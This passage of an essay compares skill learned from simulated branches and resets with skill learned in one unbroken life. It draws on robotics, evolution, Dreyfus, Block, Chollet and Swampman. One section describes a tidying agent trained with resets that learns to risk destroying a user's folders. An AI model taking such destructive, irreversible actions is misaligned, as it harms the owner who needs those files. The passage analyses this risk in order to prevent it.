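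The acquaintances had done nothing to earn their new standing. The experimenters chose the scenarios, so the participants weren't making their own predictions about what their acquaintances would do. Still, the result shows that a brain can treat an imagined outcome much like a real one. This is useful when the imagined outcome is accurate, but someone who keeps wrongly imagining that a friend will be unkind may come to avoid the friend and never discover the mistake.

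### When the world shows the other outcome

Sometimes people find out what they would have received from an option they declined. *Behavioural task variants and computational model* describes two versions of a simple choice task. In one, participants see only the outcome of the option they chose. In the other, they see both outcomes, and the model can update the values of both options, with separate learning rates.

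Seeing both outcomes comes close to having a real branch. If two slot machines draw their prizes before a player picks one, and the screen then shows both prizes, the player learns exactly what the other machine would have paid on that turn. This seems to remove Holland's fundamental problem, but only if we assume that the player's choice didn't affect the other prize. Small investors can usually make the same assumption about a share they decided not to buy, since their order would hardly have moved the price.

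People don't always make full use of what they learn about options they didn't choose. In *The Computational Development of Reinforcement Learning during Adolescence*, adolescents learned less than adults from the outcomes of those options. But in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, Lau, Sakaki and colleagues (2026) describe a strong urge to find out what an unchosen option would have brought, even at the risk of regret. They studied this urge with a version of a game in which players earn more by pumping up a balloon but lose their earnings if it bursts. A player who stops early may want to know how much further the balloon would have gone.

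This kind of regret begins early in life. *Thinking about possibilities* describes a study in which Gautam and colleagues showed children aged four to nine that they had missed a better reward, and even young children regretted it. Grohn (2022), in *Counterfactual outcomes affect reward expectation and prediction errors in macaque frontal cortex*, reports that unchosen outcomes also had effects in three monkeys.

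When the other outcome is hidden, a learner can sometimes infer it. If exactly one of two cups hides a nut, finding one cup empty reveals that the nut is under the other. *Spontaneous instrumental avoidance learning in social contexts* tests models that treat a good result for the chosen option as a bad result for the other. *Fictive Learning Augments Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in the Two-Step Task* proposes a more flexible rule that adjusts the update to an untried action according to how closely the learner believes the two outcomes are related. If the chosen option does 1 point better than expected and the learner believes the correlation is −0.8, the untried option gets an update of −0.8 before the learning rate applies. This update only adds error if the options are actually unrelated.

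The brain appears to handle inferred and observed outcomes in similar ways. *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for inferred relationships in a structured world* (Witkowski, Park and Boorman, 2022) found that part of the prefrontal cortex used a common code for both. The shared code makes inference powerful, but it may also let false inferences affect later choices as much as observations do.

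Feedback on a declined option usually covers only the immediate result. Someone who turns down a job may learn what salary the successful candidate got, but not whom they themselves would have met at work or what they would have been doing five years later. A rollout from a saved state can show later effects because it continues after the first action.

### Watching someone who chose otherwise

A person can learn what happens further along a path they declined by watching someone else take it. A child who stays at the bottom of a climbing frame can watch a friend climb it, get stuck and call for help. The child sees a real outcome without taking the risk. But the friend isn't the same child in the same state, so the observer has to assume what Holland calls unit homogeneity, that one person can stand in for another.

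This assumption is weakest for skills that depend on the body. Infants differ in which slopes they can manage, so seeing another infant walk safely down a 20-degree slope is poor evidence that the observer can do the same. Watching works better for facts that don't depend on who acts, such as which cupboard contains the biscuits.

Watching many people doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Hikers who take a steep path may arrive earlier because they are fitter, not because the path is faster. Random assignment would remove this bias, but people seldom choose their paths at random.

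### Many lives from similar genomes

Evolution can carry information from one life to the next. Suppose a faint smell marks a door that leads to a fatal trap. An animal that goes through the door dies, so it can't learn from its mistake. But if a dislike of the smell is heritable, animals that have it will leave more descendants, and later generations will avoid the door without being taught.

This makes evolution an *outer loop* of learning around the inner loop of each individual's experience. *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?* (Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues, 2024) presents a simple model of the two loops. In each life, the agent has 100 turns to choose among ten slot machines, or *arms*, with different average payouts.

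The agent has two parts. The *extrinsic learner* starts each life with no information about the arms and estimates each arm's value from the payouts it receives. The *intrinsic learner* is a small neural network with a memory, trained over 500,000 lives. During a life, it normally receives only the agent's past choices, not the payouts. Each part assigns a probability to every arm, and the agent chooses according to the average of the two. If the extrinsic learner gives an arm a probability of 0.9 and the intrinsic learner gives it 0.3, the agent chooses that arm with a probability of 0.6.

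Sandbrink and colleagues therefore define *intrinsic motivation* as motivation that doesn't depend on the rewards the individual has received, although rewards in earlier lives have shaped it. They put the inherited knowledge into motivation because motivation acts before a choice, while a penalty comes after it and so can't prevent a fatal first mistake.

They compared the agent with two standard exploration rules. One picks an arm at random on half of its turns. The other, *upper confidence bound* (UCB), gives a bonus to arms it has tried less often. The table shows the average total payout per life.

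| Payouts | Inherited motivation | UCB | Random half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed within a life, new in each life | 87.7 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
| The same arm is best in every life | 999.9 | 908.2 | 532.7 |
| 10% chance of changing after each turn | 47.0 | 43.0 | 20.0 |
| 20% chance of changing | 32.0 | 33.0 | 18.0 |
| 50% chance of changing | 12.0 | 7.8 | 17.0 |

The agent's behaviour in the second row resembles an instinct. The same arm was best in every life and gave about 10 points per turn. The agent favoured it from the first turn, so it scored almost the maximum of about 1,000 points. In the first row, no arm was best in every life, so the agent inherited a way of exploring instead. It spread its early choices over the ten arms and then formed a habit of choosing one.

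Sandbrink and colleagues report a standard error of 25.9 for the first result, a score of 87.7, which would put it only about one standard error above random exploration. But their significance test implies a lead of 17 standard errors, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. The comparison also handicaps the standard rules, which had to give half their weight to exploration throughout each life, while the intrinsic learner could stop exploring.

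In the last three rows, the intrinsic learner also received the payouts, so it could detect changes. It explored more when payouts changed more often, but it clearly beat both rules only at the lowest rate of change. At 20% it matched UCB, and at 50% it scored below random exploration, though by no more than the reported error. Its training had included only rates below a third and above two-thirds.

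The model shows how knowledge can accumulate across lives even though each individual starts with no values of its own. It is less informative about the dangers of a single life, because an agent that makes a bad choice loses only one turn and then faces the same ten arms again. A test with traps would be closer to the problem that inherited fear might solve.

The outer loop also uses more information about each life than natural selection does. Sandbrink and colleagues used the record of each life to adjust the network towards choices that had preceded high payouts. Natural selection has no such record. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes it as operating on one minimal criterion, survival past reproductive age, with no error signal to show which actions were responsible. It can shape a general fear of snakes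 but can't pass on the location of a particular snake.

Many lives with similar genomes look a little like many rollouts from one prompt, but even identical genomes don't produce identical starting states. In 2017, David Bierbach, Kate Laskowski and Max Wolf reported that Amazon mollies, fish that reproduce by cloning themselves, developed lasting differences in behaviour even when they were separated at birth and raised in nearly identical tanks. In a 2013 study, Julia Freund and colleagues kept 40 genetically identical mice together in a large, varied enclosure for three months. The mice grew more different in how much they explored, and those that explored more had more new neurons in the hippocampus.

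The fish are stronger evidence than the mice, which could have had different experiences within their shared enclosure. Small differences before birth, or chance events in development, may be enough to make genetically identical animals diverge. A trainer can start a thousand simulated robots from exactly the same state, but a breeder can't do this with animals, even clones.

The immune system comes closer to running real alternatives within one life. Hamidi and Deacon write that it makes cells with partly random combinations of DNA and selects those that recognise a foreign substance, even one new to both the individual and its ancestors. Many variants face the same real invader at about the same time. But the variants are cells, and the animal as a whole still follows only one course of action. Some researchers have proposed that brains copy and select patterns of activity in a similar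 way, though Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge that this is still hypothetical.

### Imagined and real branches

An imagined branch repeats the errors of the learner's own model, which a real branch can expose. A child who believes that a frozen pond will hold their weight will imagine a safe crossing every time, even if the ice would crack at the first real step.

A perfect model removes this difference for any single prediction. A chess player who correctly imagines a move arrives at the same position as one who makes it on a board. The player can still learn a great deal from imagining moves, because knowing the rules doesn't mean knowing everything that follows from them. Hamidi and Deacon expect look-ahead search to be efficient when the learner's model is accurate enough and solutions are easy to represent and check. MuZero shows that search can work well even inside a learned model. But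 the learner needs real outcomes to find out whether its model is accurate.

Even a very accurate model can fail over a long period. In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow rapidly. An error of one part in a million that doubles every second becomes as large as the quantity itself in 20 seconds. Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2026) examine this problem in *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning*. Real branches of such a system also diverge unless they start from exactly the same state, but each one is still something that could actually happen.

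A learner can rely less on the model by keeping what it observed and imagining only the effect of a different action. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) train a *counterfactual world model* to do this in *Look Back*. Suppose a farmer waters a field in a drought and harvests 6 tonnes, and the model estimates that the same field would have yielded 4 tonnes without water in that drought. Watering then gets credit for 2 tonnes, whereas comparing the harvest with the 8 tonnes of an average year would make watering look like a mistake. The model doesn't have to predict the drought because the farmer has already observed it. Kim and colleagues show that such models are easier to learn than ordinary world models when the effects of actions are easier to predict than the rest of the environment.

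This method also limits the damage a wrong model can do, because it uses the imagined outcome only as a baseline for judging a real one. If the baseline is 2 tonnes too high for every action, every action looks 2 tonnes worse and their order doesn't change. Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their baselines leave the average update correct and make updates less noisy. By contrast, the people who imagined meeting their acquaintances used the imagined outcomes as rewards, so no real outcome could correct them.

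Full feedback on a declined option belongs with real branches, even though the learner never takes that action, because the outcome comes from outside the learner. The second slot machine's prize, for example, comes from the machine and can surprise the player. The card game falls in between, because the opponent supplied its card and the player worked out the rest from the rules.

An inaccurate simulator is harder to classify. When a simulated ANYmal slips, the fall can contradict what the policy predicted, so it is a real branch of the simulated world. For the robot that will walk on actual stairs, the fall is closer to an imagined branch, because it repeats the errors of the engineers' model instead of the robot's own. More rollouts can't correct those errors. If a policy succeeds 80% of the time in simulation and 50% of the time on hardware, 10,000 simulated trials will measure the 80%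 to within about a percentage point but won't reveal the 50%. Similarly, if a language model's grader marks some correct answers wrong, sampling more answers gives a better estimate of the grader's verdict, but only an independent check can reveal that the grader is mistaken.

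## Does competence learned from branches differ in kind?

Picture two robots that cross the same cluttered room equally well. One robot's policy comes from thousands of simulated copies that the simulator stood up again after every fall. The other's comes from a single body that never had a reset. The claim that their competence differs in kind could mean three things:

- *The behaviour differs.* One robot can do something that the other could never learn to do, however long it trained. Tests can show this. An experimenter could wet the floor or jam a knee joint, and see whether a gap remains as the weaker robot gets more training.
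- *The internal organization differs.* Both robots do the same things, but by different means. One might store a response for every arrangement of the furniture, while the other works out a route. Evidence would come from examining the networks, or from the mistakes each robot makes in a new room.
- *The history alone makes the difference.* The robots match in everything they do and in every part, yet only one of them has the skill, because of how it learned. No test of the robots could confirm or refute this, so the case for it has to rest on an argument about what a skill is.

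Evidence for one claim may not support the others. A robot may slip on a wet floor only because it trained in a simulator without water. That is a difference in behaviour, but training on more varied branches would remove it.

### Exact credit and lasting damage

At first, it seemed that the ability to assign exact credit to a single action and the ability to recover from one's own lasting mistakes might each come from only one kind of learning.

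Restarting lets a trainer measure an action's average effect precisely, which a single life doesn't allow. But this happens only during training, and the finished policy runs without a simulator. Once it controls a real robot, it can't go back and compare alternatives, just as a toddler can't. The measurements affect what the robot can do only by changing the policy's weights, and noisier evidence could in principle lead to similar weights more slowly. The proofs by Mhammedi and colleagues don't settle whether the competence differs in kind, because the claim that a learner without saved states would fail is only their conjecture. The Brute did gain an ability that no single life could supply, but that ability was useless outside a game that repeats exactly.

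Lasting mistakes are a better candidate. Consider an agent that tidies a computer. A quick command saves it time worth 1 point, but has a 1% chance of destroying a folder. If the trainer restores the folder before the next task, the agent loses only the current task, worth 10 points. The expected loss is 0.1 points, so the agent learns to use the command. On a real computer, the owner might need that folder for the next 200 tasks. If each is worth 10 points, the expected loss is 20 points, and the agent should avoid the command.

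The trainer can correct this without giving up resets. Subtracting 2,000 points for each destroyed folder would make the expected loss realistic. The trainer could instead run 200 tasks before restoring anything, which would also give the agent practice at working around the damage. Farrahi and Mahmood's simulated Hopper stopped diving for points once each fall lowered its score enough. In both cases, the reward left out a loss that would have continued without the reset, an omission that is easy to make when training uses resets.

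Learning from branches has an advantage when a mistake is fatal, because a learner with one life can't learn from an action that ends it. A trainer can let a thousand simulated robots fall into a ravine and end up with a policy that keeps away from the edge, as long as the simulator includes a ravine.

Testing an agent after training can't establish that resets made it careless. An agent that deletes a folder may have misread its instructions, or may not know that the deletion is permanent. To isolate the effect of resets, an experimenter could train four versions of one agent on the same number of tasks. Two would have their folders restored after each task and two would not, and one in each pair would lose points for lasting damage. If the penalty alone made the agents careful, the reward would explain the carelessness. If agents with restored folders remained careless despite a realistic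 penalty, the resets would be contributing to it as well.

### Risk and commitment

Some philosophers think a learner needs more than an accurate penalty. Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of artificial intelligence, held that people become skilled only by caring about what happens. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) summarises the model of skill he developed with his brother Stuart. A novice follows explicit rules, and an advanced beginner starts to notice patterns, such as the sound of an overworked engine. A competent performer chooses a plan and becomes more emotionally involved in the result. A proficient performer sees immediately what matters but still deliberates about what to do, and an expert usually acts without deliberating.

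Emotional involvement grows at the competent stage because the learner is now partly responsible for the outcome. A novice whose cake collapses can blame the recipe, but a cook who planned the whole meal has to accept that the plan was bad. In *Kierkegaard on the Internet* (1996), Dreyfus draws on Kierkegaard's complaint that the press encouraged "risk-free anonymity" and so undermined responsibility and commitment. He later argued that learners who interact only online, where they risk little, can't get beyond competence. By the same reasoning, a policy would never become expert if the trainer erased all its failures.

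AlphaZero is an obvious counterexample if expertise means expert performance. It played 44 million games of chess against itself, risking nothing, and then beat a leading chess program. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that the model describes how people learn. That is plausible, but then the model gives no reason to expect a limit on what a program can learn from branches.

The model also has to explain how infants learn to walk when their falls have very minor consequences. Its defenders can't easily dismiss walking as a lesser kind of skill, because Rousse and Dreyfus argue in *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* that everyday and specialised skills are fundamentally continuous. They use walking down a crowded street as an example of the familiarity that guides experienced performers.

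A better reply is that a learner can care about success without suffering from errors, as when an infant wants to reach a toy but isn't bothered by falling. Ossmy and colleagues' robots, for example, did best with no penalty for falling, but they still earned points for distance. However, this version of the claim no longer excludes learning from branches, because reward can give success the same role in a simulator. Someone who insists that reward isn't real caring has to say what real caring would enable a robot to do, because anything that makes no difference to what the robot can do isn't part of its competence.

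Downes argues against Dreyfus that people acting over the internet can still risk money, reputation or even physical harm. An AI agent with access to a bank account can likewise cause a real loss, though the account's owner bears it. The consequences of an agent's actions depend on what it is connected to, but how its owner and trainer respond determines whether the agent bears them.

Psychologists also disagree with Dreyfus's model of how people become experts. Rousse and Scapini mention Fernand Gobet, who thinks it gives far too little weight to analysis and search, and Anders Ericsson, who attributed elite performance to deliberate practice. This is effortful training on specific weaknesses with guided feedback. Rousse and Scapini reply that deliberate practice fits the model, since experts who want to keep improving step back from fluent performance and make a deliberate effort. If so,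 expertise depends partly on something that resembles a reset. A violinist who plays one difficult bar forty times returns to almost the same starting point each time and compares the results, with nothing at stake until the concert.

Commitment can also mean sticking to a decision. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* considers a person who has to do something unpleasant by Friday and could put it off every day until then. People often plan such a task for early in the week and then do it. The paper argues that current reinforcement learning models of human choice can't explain this, because they make a new decision at each moment, whereas a person's intention is partly protected from new temptations. This objection is about how those models represent decisions, so it would apply equally to a model that learned along a single life. A policy with a memory could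 learn from branches to carry a plan forward.

### The machine with every answer

Two systems can behave alike and still work differently. As an extreme example, the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that can hold an hour's typed conversation on any subject. The number of things that two people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, so a team of programmers lists every possible conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each reply from the person, it repeats the search with everything typed so far.

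In a second version, the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree, with one sensible reply to each thing the person could say at each point. The machine consists entirely of branches that the programmers have already worked out. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it can reply sensibly to anything. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

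He offers a more practical case for anyone who suspects that he has only changed the meaning of "intelligent". Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in the other game, waits for the second grandmaster's answer, and plays that answer against the first. Jones appears to play as well as the grandmasters, but they are playing each other. Anyone who learned of the trick would stop treating the games as evidence of Jones's ability.

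One objection is that by this standard any machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own even if the parents did much to produce it. His machine lacks such methods, and a programmer wrote down any clever joke it makes.

The example shows that two systems can behave alike but be organized differently. Block's argument is about how the machine produces an answer now, so it doesn't count against branches as a way of learning. The machine would be just as unintelligent if it had filled its table during one very long life. A network that works out its answers isn't a table merely because it trained on many branches.

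A real network also can't store every answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are nonsense, but there are still too many sensible ones to list. The network has to respond to new text using something more compact than a list, which might be anything from a crude match to similar text it has seen to a general method.

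### Skill that experience can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet describes a less extreme example, a program that stores a good action for each of many situations but doesn't need a complete list. In a new situation, it takes the action stored for the most similar one. It can handle small changes, but more data doesn't make it better at measuring how similar two situations are. With enough stored situations, it could still play any video game well, because the designers could keep generating examples until every situation in the game had a close match.

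Chollet concludes that high skill is poor evidence of general ability when a system has unlimited experience. Skill is better evidence in people because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also help with other things. A program that learned in a different way may have no such abilities.

His main example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat leading players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years of simulated play. It could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

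Chollet distinguishes several degrees of generalization. *Local generalization* covers new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs of cats. *Broad generalization* covers a range of related tasks, including situations the designers didn't foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. *Extreme generalization* covers new tasks that resemble earlier ones only abstractly. He also asks whether a situation is new to the system's developers as well as to the system. If engineers expect slippery floors and include them in the simulation, a robot that stays upright on ice has benefited from their foresight.

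By this standard, the evidence from systems that learned from branches is mixed. In simulation, Luo and colleagues' humanoid controller handled kinds of movement that were absent from its training. It can't have done so by storing every posture, because dividing the range of each of the robot's 29 joints into only ten positions gives 10²⁹ postures, or about 160 quadrillion for every step of training. But people use only a tiny fraction of those postures, so the training may have covered the useful ones densely enough for local generalization to be sufficient.

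Yuan and colleagues' results on string puzzles are a stronger challenge to the idea that branches produce only stored responses. A model that learned from its own attempts at the puzzles gained a more general ability than one that copied correct solutions. The ability was still narrow, since the new problems the first model could solve were longer versions of those in training.

Chollet also noted in 2019 that he knew of no application of AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. AlphaProof has since used a search adapted from AlphaZero to prove theorems. Researchers trained a new network for this instead of reusing AlphaZero's chess network, so the example supports Chollet's distinction between a general process and the specialised programs it produces.

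Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalize to the new tasks. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers this among several definitions and welcomes its shift in emphasis from the results of training to the process of learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one sign of it.

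This definition makes it harder to separate efficiency from ability. If a robot needs centuries of simulated practice for each new skill and a child needs an afternoon, only the child can use a new skill the same day. A large enough difference in learning speed therefore becomes a difference in competence when the learner has to handle new tasks.

But Chollet's argument is about the amount of experience, not whether it came from branches. A program that stored situations throughout an unbroken life of 45,000 years would generalize just as poorly. Branches matter because they make it practical to gather that much experience. A child who could rewind time would presumably still learn quickly, and would have an extra way to find out which action had worked.

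### The student with 10,000 hours

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument about language models in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview published in November 2025. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises all the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Both Sutskever and Patel thought the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever said current models resemble the first student, but with even more practice, which would explain why they can do well on tests and then make basic mistakes in ordinary work.

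Sutskever's comparison of the two students doesn't show that so much practice made the first one less adaptable. Suppose a contest score is talent plus one point for every 100 hours of practice. If both students score 110, the one with 10,000 hours has a talent of 10, and the one with 100 hours has a talent of 109. The second student would have the better career because of talent, and cutting the first student's practice to 100 hours would only reduce the score to 11. Sutskever himself said that the second student has "it". He also suggested that reinforcement learning may make models too narrowly focused, but that is a separate claim, and testing it would require comparing the same model with and without the training.

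The comparison is even less informative about branches, since both students learn along a single life. They differ in talent and in how much they specialised. Trainers can also specialise a model too much, and Sutskever suspects that they do so when they choose training tasks that resemble well-known tests. Broader tasks might help, whether or not the model learned from branches.

Elsewhere in the interview, Sutskever said he expects value functions, which improve credit assignment, to make reinforcement learning more efficient. But he thinks anything they make possible is also possible without them, only more slowly. He sees the fundamental problem as the fact that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said evolution may explain how easily people learn to see and move, but is less likely to explain how they learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution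 to have shaped. He therefore suspects that people simply have a better way of learning.

Yuan and colleagues used invented puzzles to show that reinforcement learning can improve generalization, but they didn't compare the model with a person who had had the same practice. Sutskever also said that training a robot in the real world to pick up new skills as quickly as a person seems far out of reach. The soft robot that quickly learned to balance a puck is slight evidence against that view, though nobody trained it on a second, unrelated skill.

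### A duplicate with no past

Two systems with the same behaviour and organization may have different histories. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson nevertheless held that Swampman has no thoughts and "can't recognize anything, since it never cognized anything in the first place".

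The philosopher Ruth Millikan had proposed a similar case for a different reason. In *On Swampkinds*, she explains that Davidson was concerned with Swampman's missing personal past, while she was more concerned with his missing evolutionary past. On her view, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts get reproduced. Swampman's organs have no such ancestors. She writes that if his brain would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. She concludes that he doesn't think at all, since nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly.

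*Teleosemantic* theories explain what a thought is about by the history of selection behind it. Swampman is widely considered their greatest weakness. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports that Swampman was the most important reason colleagues gave, when asked informally, for rejecting such theories. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, reports that several defenders consider the case irrelevant, because Swampman is fictitious and their theory is about real organisms. An online post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests distinguishing two senses of being optimized. Swampman is not "historically-optimized", because no process shaped him for anything, but he is "structurally-optimized", because his parts are arranged as if one had.

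Two robots could in principle have identical bodies and weights even if one learned from thousands of branches and the other from a single life, though training would almost certainly never produce such a match. Given the same sensor readings and random numbers, the two robots would do exactly the same thing.

Many philosophers treat an ability as a kind of disposition. On a simple version of this view, a robot can climb stairs if it would reach the top when it tried, in suitable conditions. The identical robots must then have the same abilities. Gilbert Ryle, whom Block discusses, made a similar point about dispositions in general. To call glass brittle is only to say that it breaks easily, regardless of how it became brittle.

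Millikan argues against relying on dispositions alone, though her argument concerns what thoughts are about. Swampman would normally respond to Davidson's wife as Davidson did, which might suggest that he can think about her. But he would also respond that way to a lookalike from Australia, and he might not respond that way to Davidson's wife if she were well disguised. To say which responses count, we need to know which conditions are normal for him. We can't identify those conditions by averaging over human history, because he isn't part of it, and he has no past of his own.

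Her challenge is strongest for abilities that involve a particular person or thing. A robot's ability to recognise its owner, as distinct from anyone who looks like the owner, may well depend on whom it has met. The challenge is much weaker for abilities such as climbing stairs, which an engineer can test by specifying dry concrete, steps 20 centimetres high and a full battery, then counting the successes. Davidson doesn't deny Swampman abilities of this sort, since in his story Swampman walks out of the swamp to the house.

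Both views therefore have awkward consequences. People who define ability by dispositions must leave some abilities vague or admit that those abilities depend on the past. People who insist on history must say that one of two identical robots lacks a skill, although no employer, engineer or insurer would ever have a reason to prefer the other. They could avoid this by using "skill" as we use "veteran", since an exact copy of a veteran could do everything the veteran can do but would not be a veteran. That use is reasonable, but saying that the copy lacks a skill would then no longer be a claim about what it can do.

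Even if history matters, neither philosopher's argument favours a single life over branches. The lightning involved no selection, whereas training kept both robots' weights because they worked. Millikan's theory also depends on very many lives, since a function comes from what ancestors did. Someone who wants to distinguish between the identical robots would also have to argue that selection counts only when it happens along one continuous life.

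The *enactive* approach to the mind might supply one. It treats perceiving and thinking as things a living body does in its surroundings. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Xabier Barandiaran develop such an account in *Sensorimotor Life* (2017), where skills grow out of habits a body forms in dealing with its world. Using a habit helps to maintain it, and habits support and constrain one another. Adolph's finding that infants have to relearn caution when they switch from crawling to walking fits this account well.

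If such an account is about how habits are organized now, experiments can test it. A child's habits change with use and may fade without it, while a policy with fixed weights stays the same whether or not the robot walks. But this difference comes from fixing the weights, since a robot that first learned from branches and then kept learning would also have habits that changed with use. If the account instead treats a skill's history as part of what the skill is, it faces the same difficulty with identical robots as any other historical view.

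Past training can still be useful evidence of a system's organization and behaviour when nobody can inspect the system fully. If an agent's trainer always restored deleted folders, it would be sensible to test how the agent handles deletion before giving it access to real folders. If we already knew what the agent would do in every situation, learning how it was trained wouldn't change our predictions.

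### Who the learner is

The comparison so far has assumed one learner on each side. The same toddler acts, bears the consequences and remembers. In Luo and colleagues' training run, the simulated copies acted, and what they learned went into one shared set of weights. It is not obvious whether this was one learner with 399 years of experience or half a million learners with less than a day each.

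The mathematics of reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether competence learned from branches differs in kind. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. A learning method such as Q-learning is only one example of what an agent might do.

One answer is that the learner is the shared policy, and the copies are more like its limbs. The comparison works well for a single update, when every copy follows the same policy and all their experience goes into improving it. But a body can coordinate its limbs, whereas the simulated copies don't affect one another until the update, so a copy on a staircase gains nothing from another copy's fall before then.

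A policy trained on branches is more like a lineage than an individual. Each version of the policy is a slightly altered copy of the one before, and each simulated body contributes some experience before it ends. Like a species, the lineage can learn from mistakes that are fatal to the member that makes them. This helps explain why branches are so useful for dangerous tasks, since a fatal mistake ends only one copy, and the trainer isn't trying to improve that copy.

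However, the copies' experience goes into a single successor, whereas the experience of separate animals never merges this way. Patel raised the possibility that copies of a future AI model could learn different jobs and combine what they had learned into a single model that could do all of them. People can't do this because they can't merge their minds.

The distinction between an individual and a lineage may be less sharp than it looks. Millikan describes Michael Ghiselin and David Hull's view that a species is a single scattered individual that persists through time, with organisms as its parts. She adds that a person also persists partly by a sort of copying, since John tomorrow will be a sort of copy of John today. That is why knowing him today helps us predict him next year. By this standard, a policy that changes a little with each update has the continuity of an individual, although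 its experience comes from many bodies.

Whether the learner is the shared policy or the individual robot depends on what we want to know. If we want to know how much practice a skill required, the learner is the shared policy, which had all 399 years of it. If we want to know how a particular robot copes with a worn joint, the learner is that robot, which may remember only the last few seconds. Akkaya and colleagues' robot hand combined weights trained on pooled experience with a memory of one short, unrepeatable attempt.

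Comparisons with infants also tend to confuse how a system learned with whether it is still learning. Abel and colleagues criticise the common assumption that learning means finding a solution and then stopping, and they want researchers to study learning as continual adaptation too. The policy on the real ANYmal was fixed, whereas a toddler learns throughout the day. If the toddler copes better with new shoes, that may be because the toddler is still learning. A fair comparison would let the robot's policy keep changing after it left the simulator.

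### Robots with bodies and no single life

Having a body does not determine whether a learner has resets. Many robots learned from resets, and some learners without bodies had none. This matters because people sometimes use the lack of a single life to explain why language models differ from animals, which also have bodies.

| | Resets in training | One unbroken stream |
|---|---|---|
| Acts in the physical world | ANYmal and G1, after training in simulation | Toddlers; the soft robot that balances a puck |
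| Acts only in text or software | Language models trained with GRPO; AlphaZero | Co-Reyes and colleagues' grid learners without resets |

Any objection to language models that relies only on how they train therefore also applies to the walking robots. If a language model lacks real skill because wrong answers in training did it no harm, then so does the G1, because its simulated falls did it no harm either. If pooled experience rules out real skill in the model, it also rules it out in a controller that pooled the experience of half a million copies. Chollet's doubts about skill that comes from vast experience apply to both.

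The G1 completed almost every movement in its test on real hardware, with a real risk of damage. Someone could still say that it doesn't really know how to move, but they would be relying on its history alone, which leads to the difficulties raised by the identical robots.

One could also object that a language model has never had contact with the things it writes about. This objection doesn't depend on resets, and it applies to robots trained in simulation too. ANYmal's policy had never encountered a real stair before it left the simulator. Millikan's account may even favor the language model, because on that account what normally lies behind a thought includes contact with other people who have dealt with the thing, as well as contact with the thing itself. A language model learns from text by people who have climbed stairs, whereas ANYmal's policy learned from a simulation that engineers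 wrote. The G1's controller falls in between, because it learned in simulation to imitate recordings of real people.

A body may still matter for other reasons. A robot has to keep its balance while its motors heat up and its battery runs down, and it can't pause the world while it decides what to do. An argument based on facts like these would group ANYmal with the toddler rather than with the language model, even though ANYmal and the language model both learned with resets.
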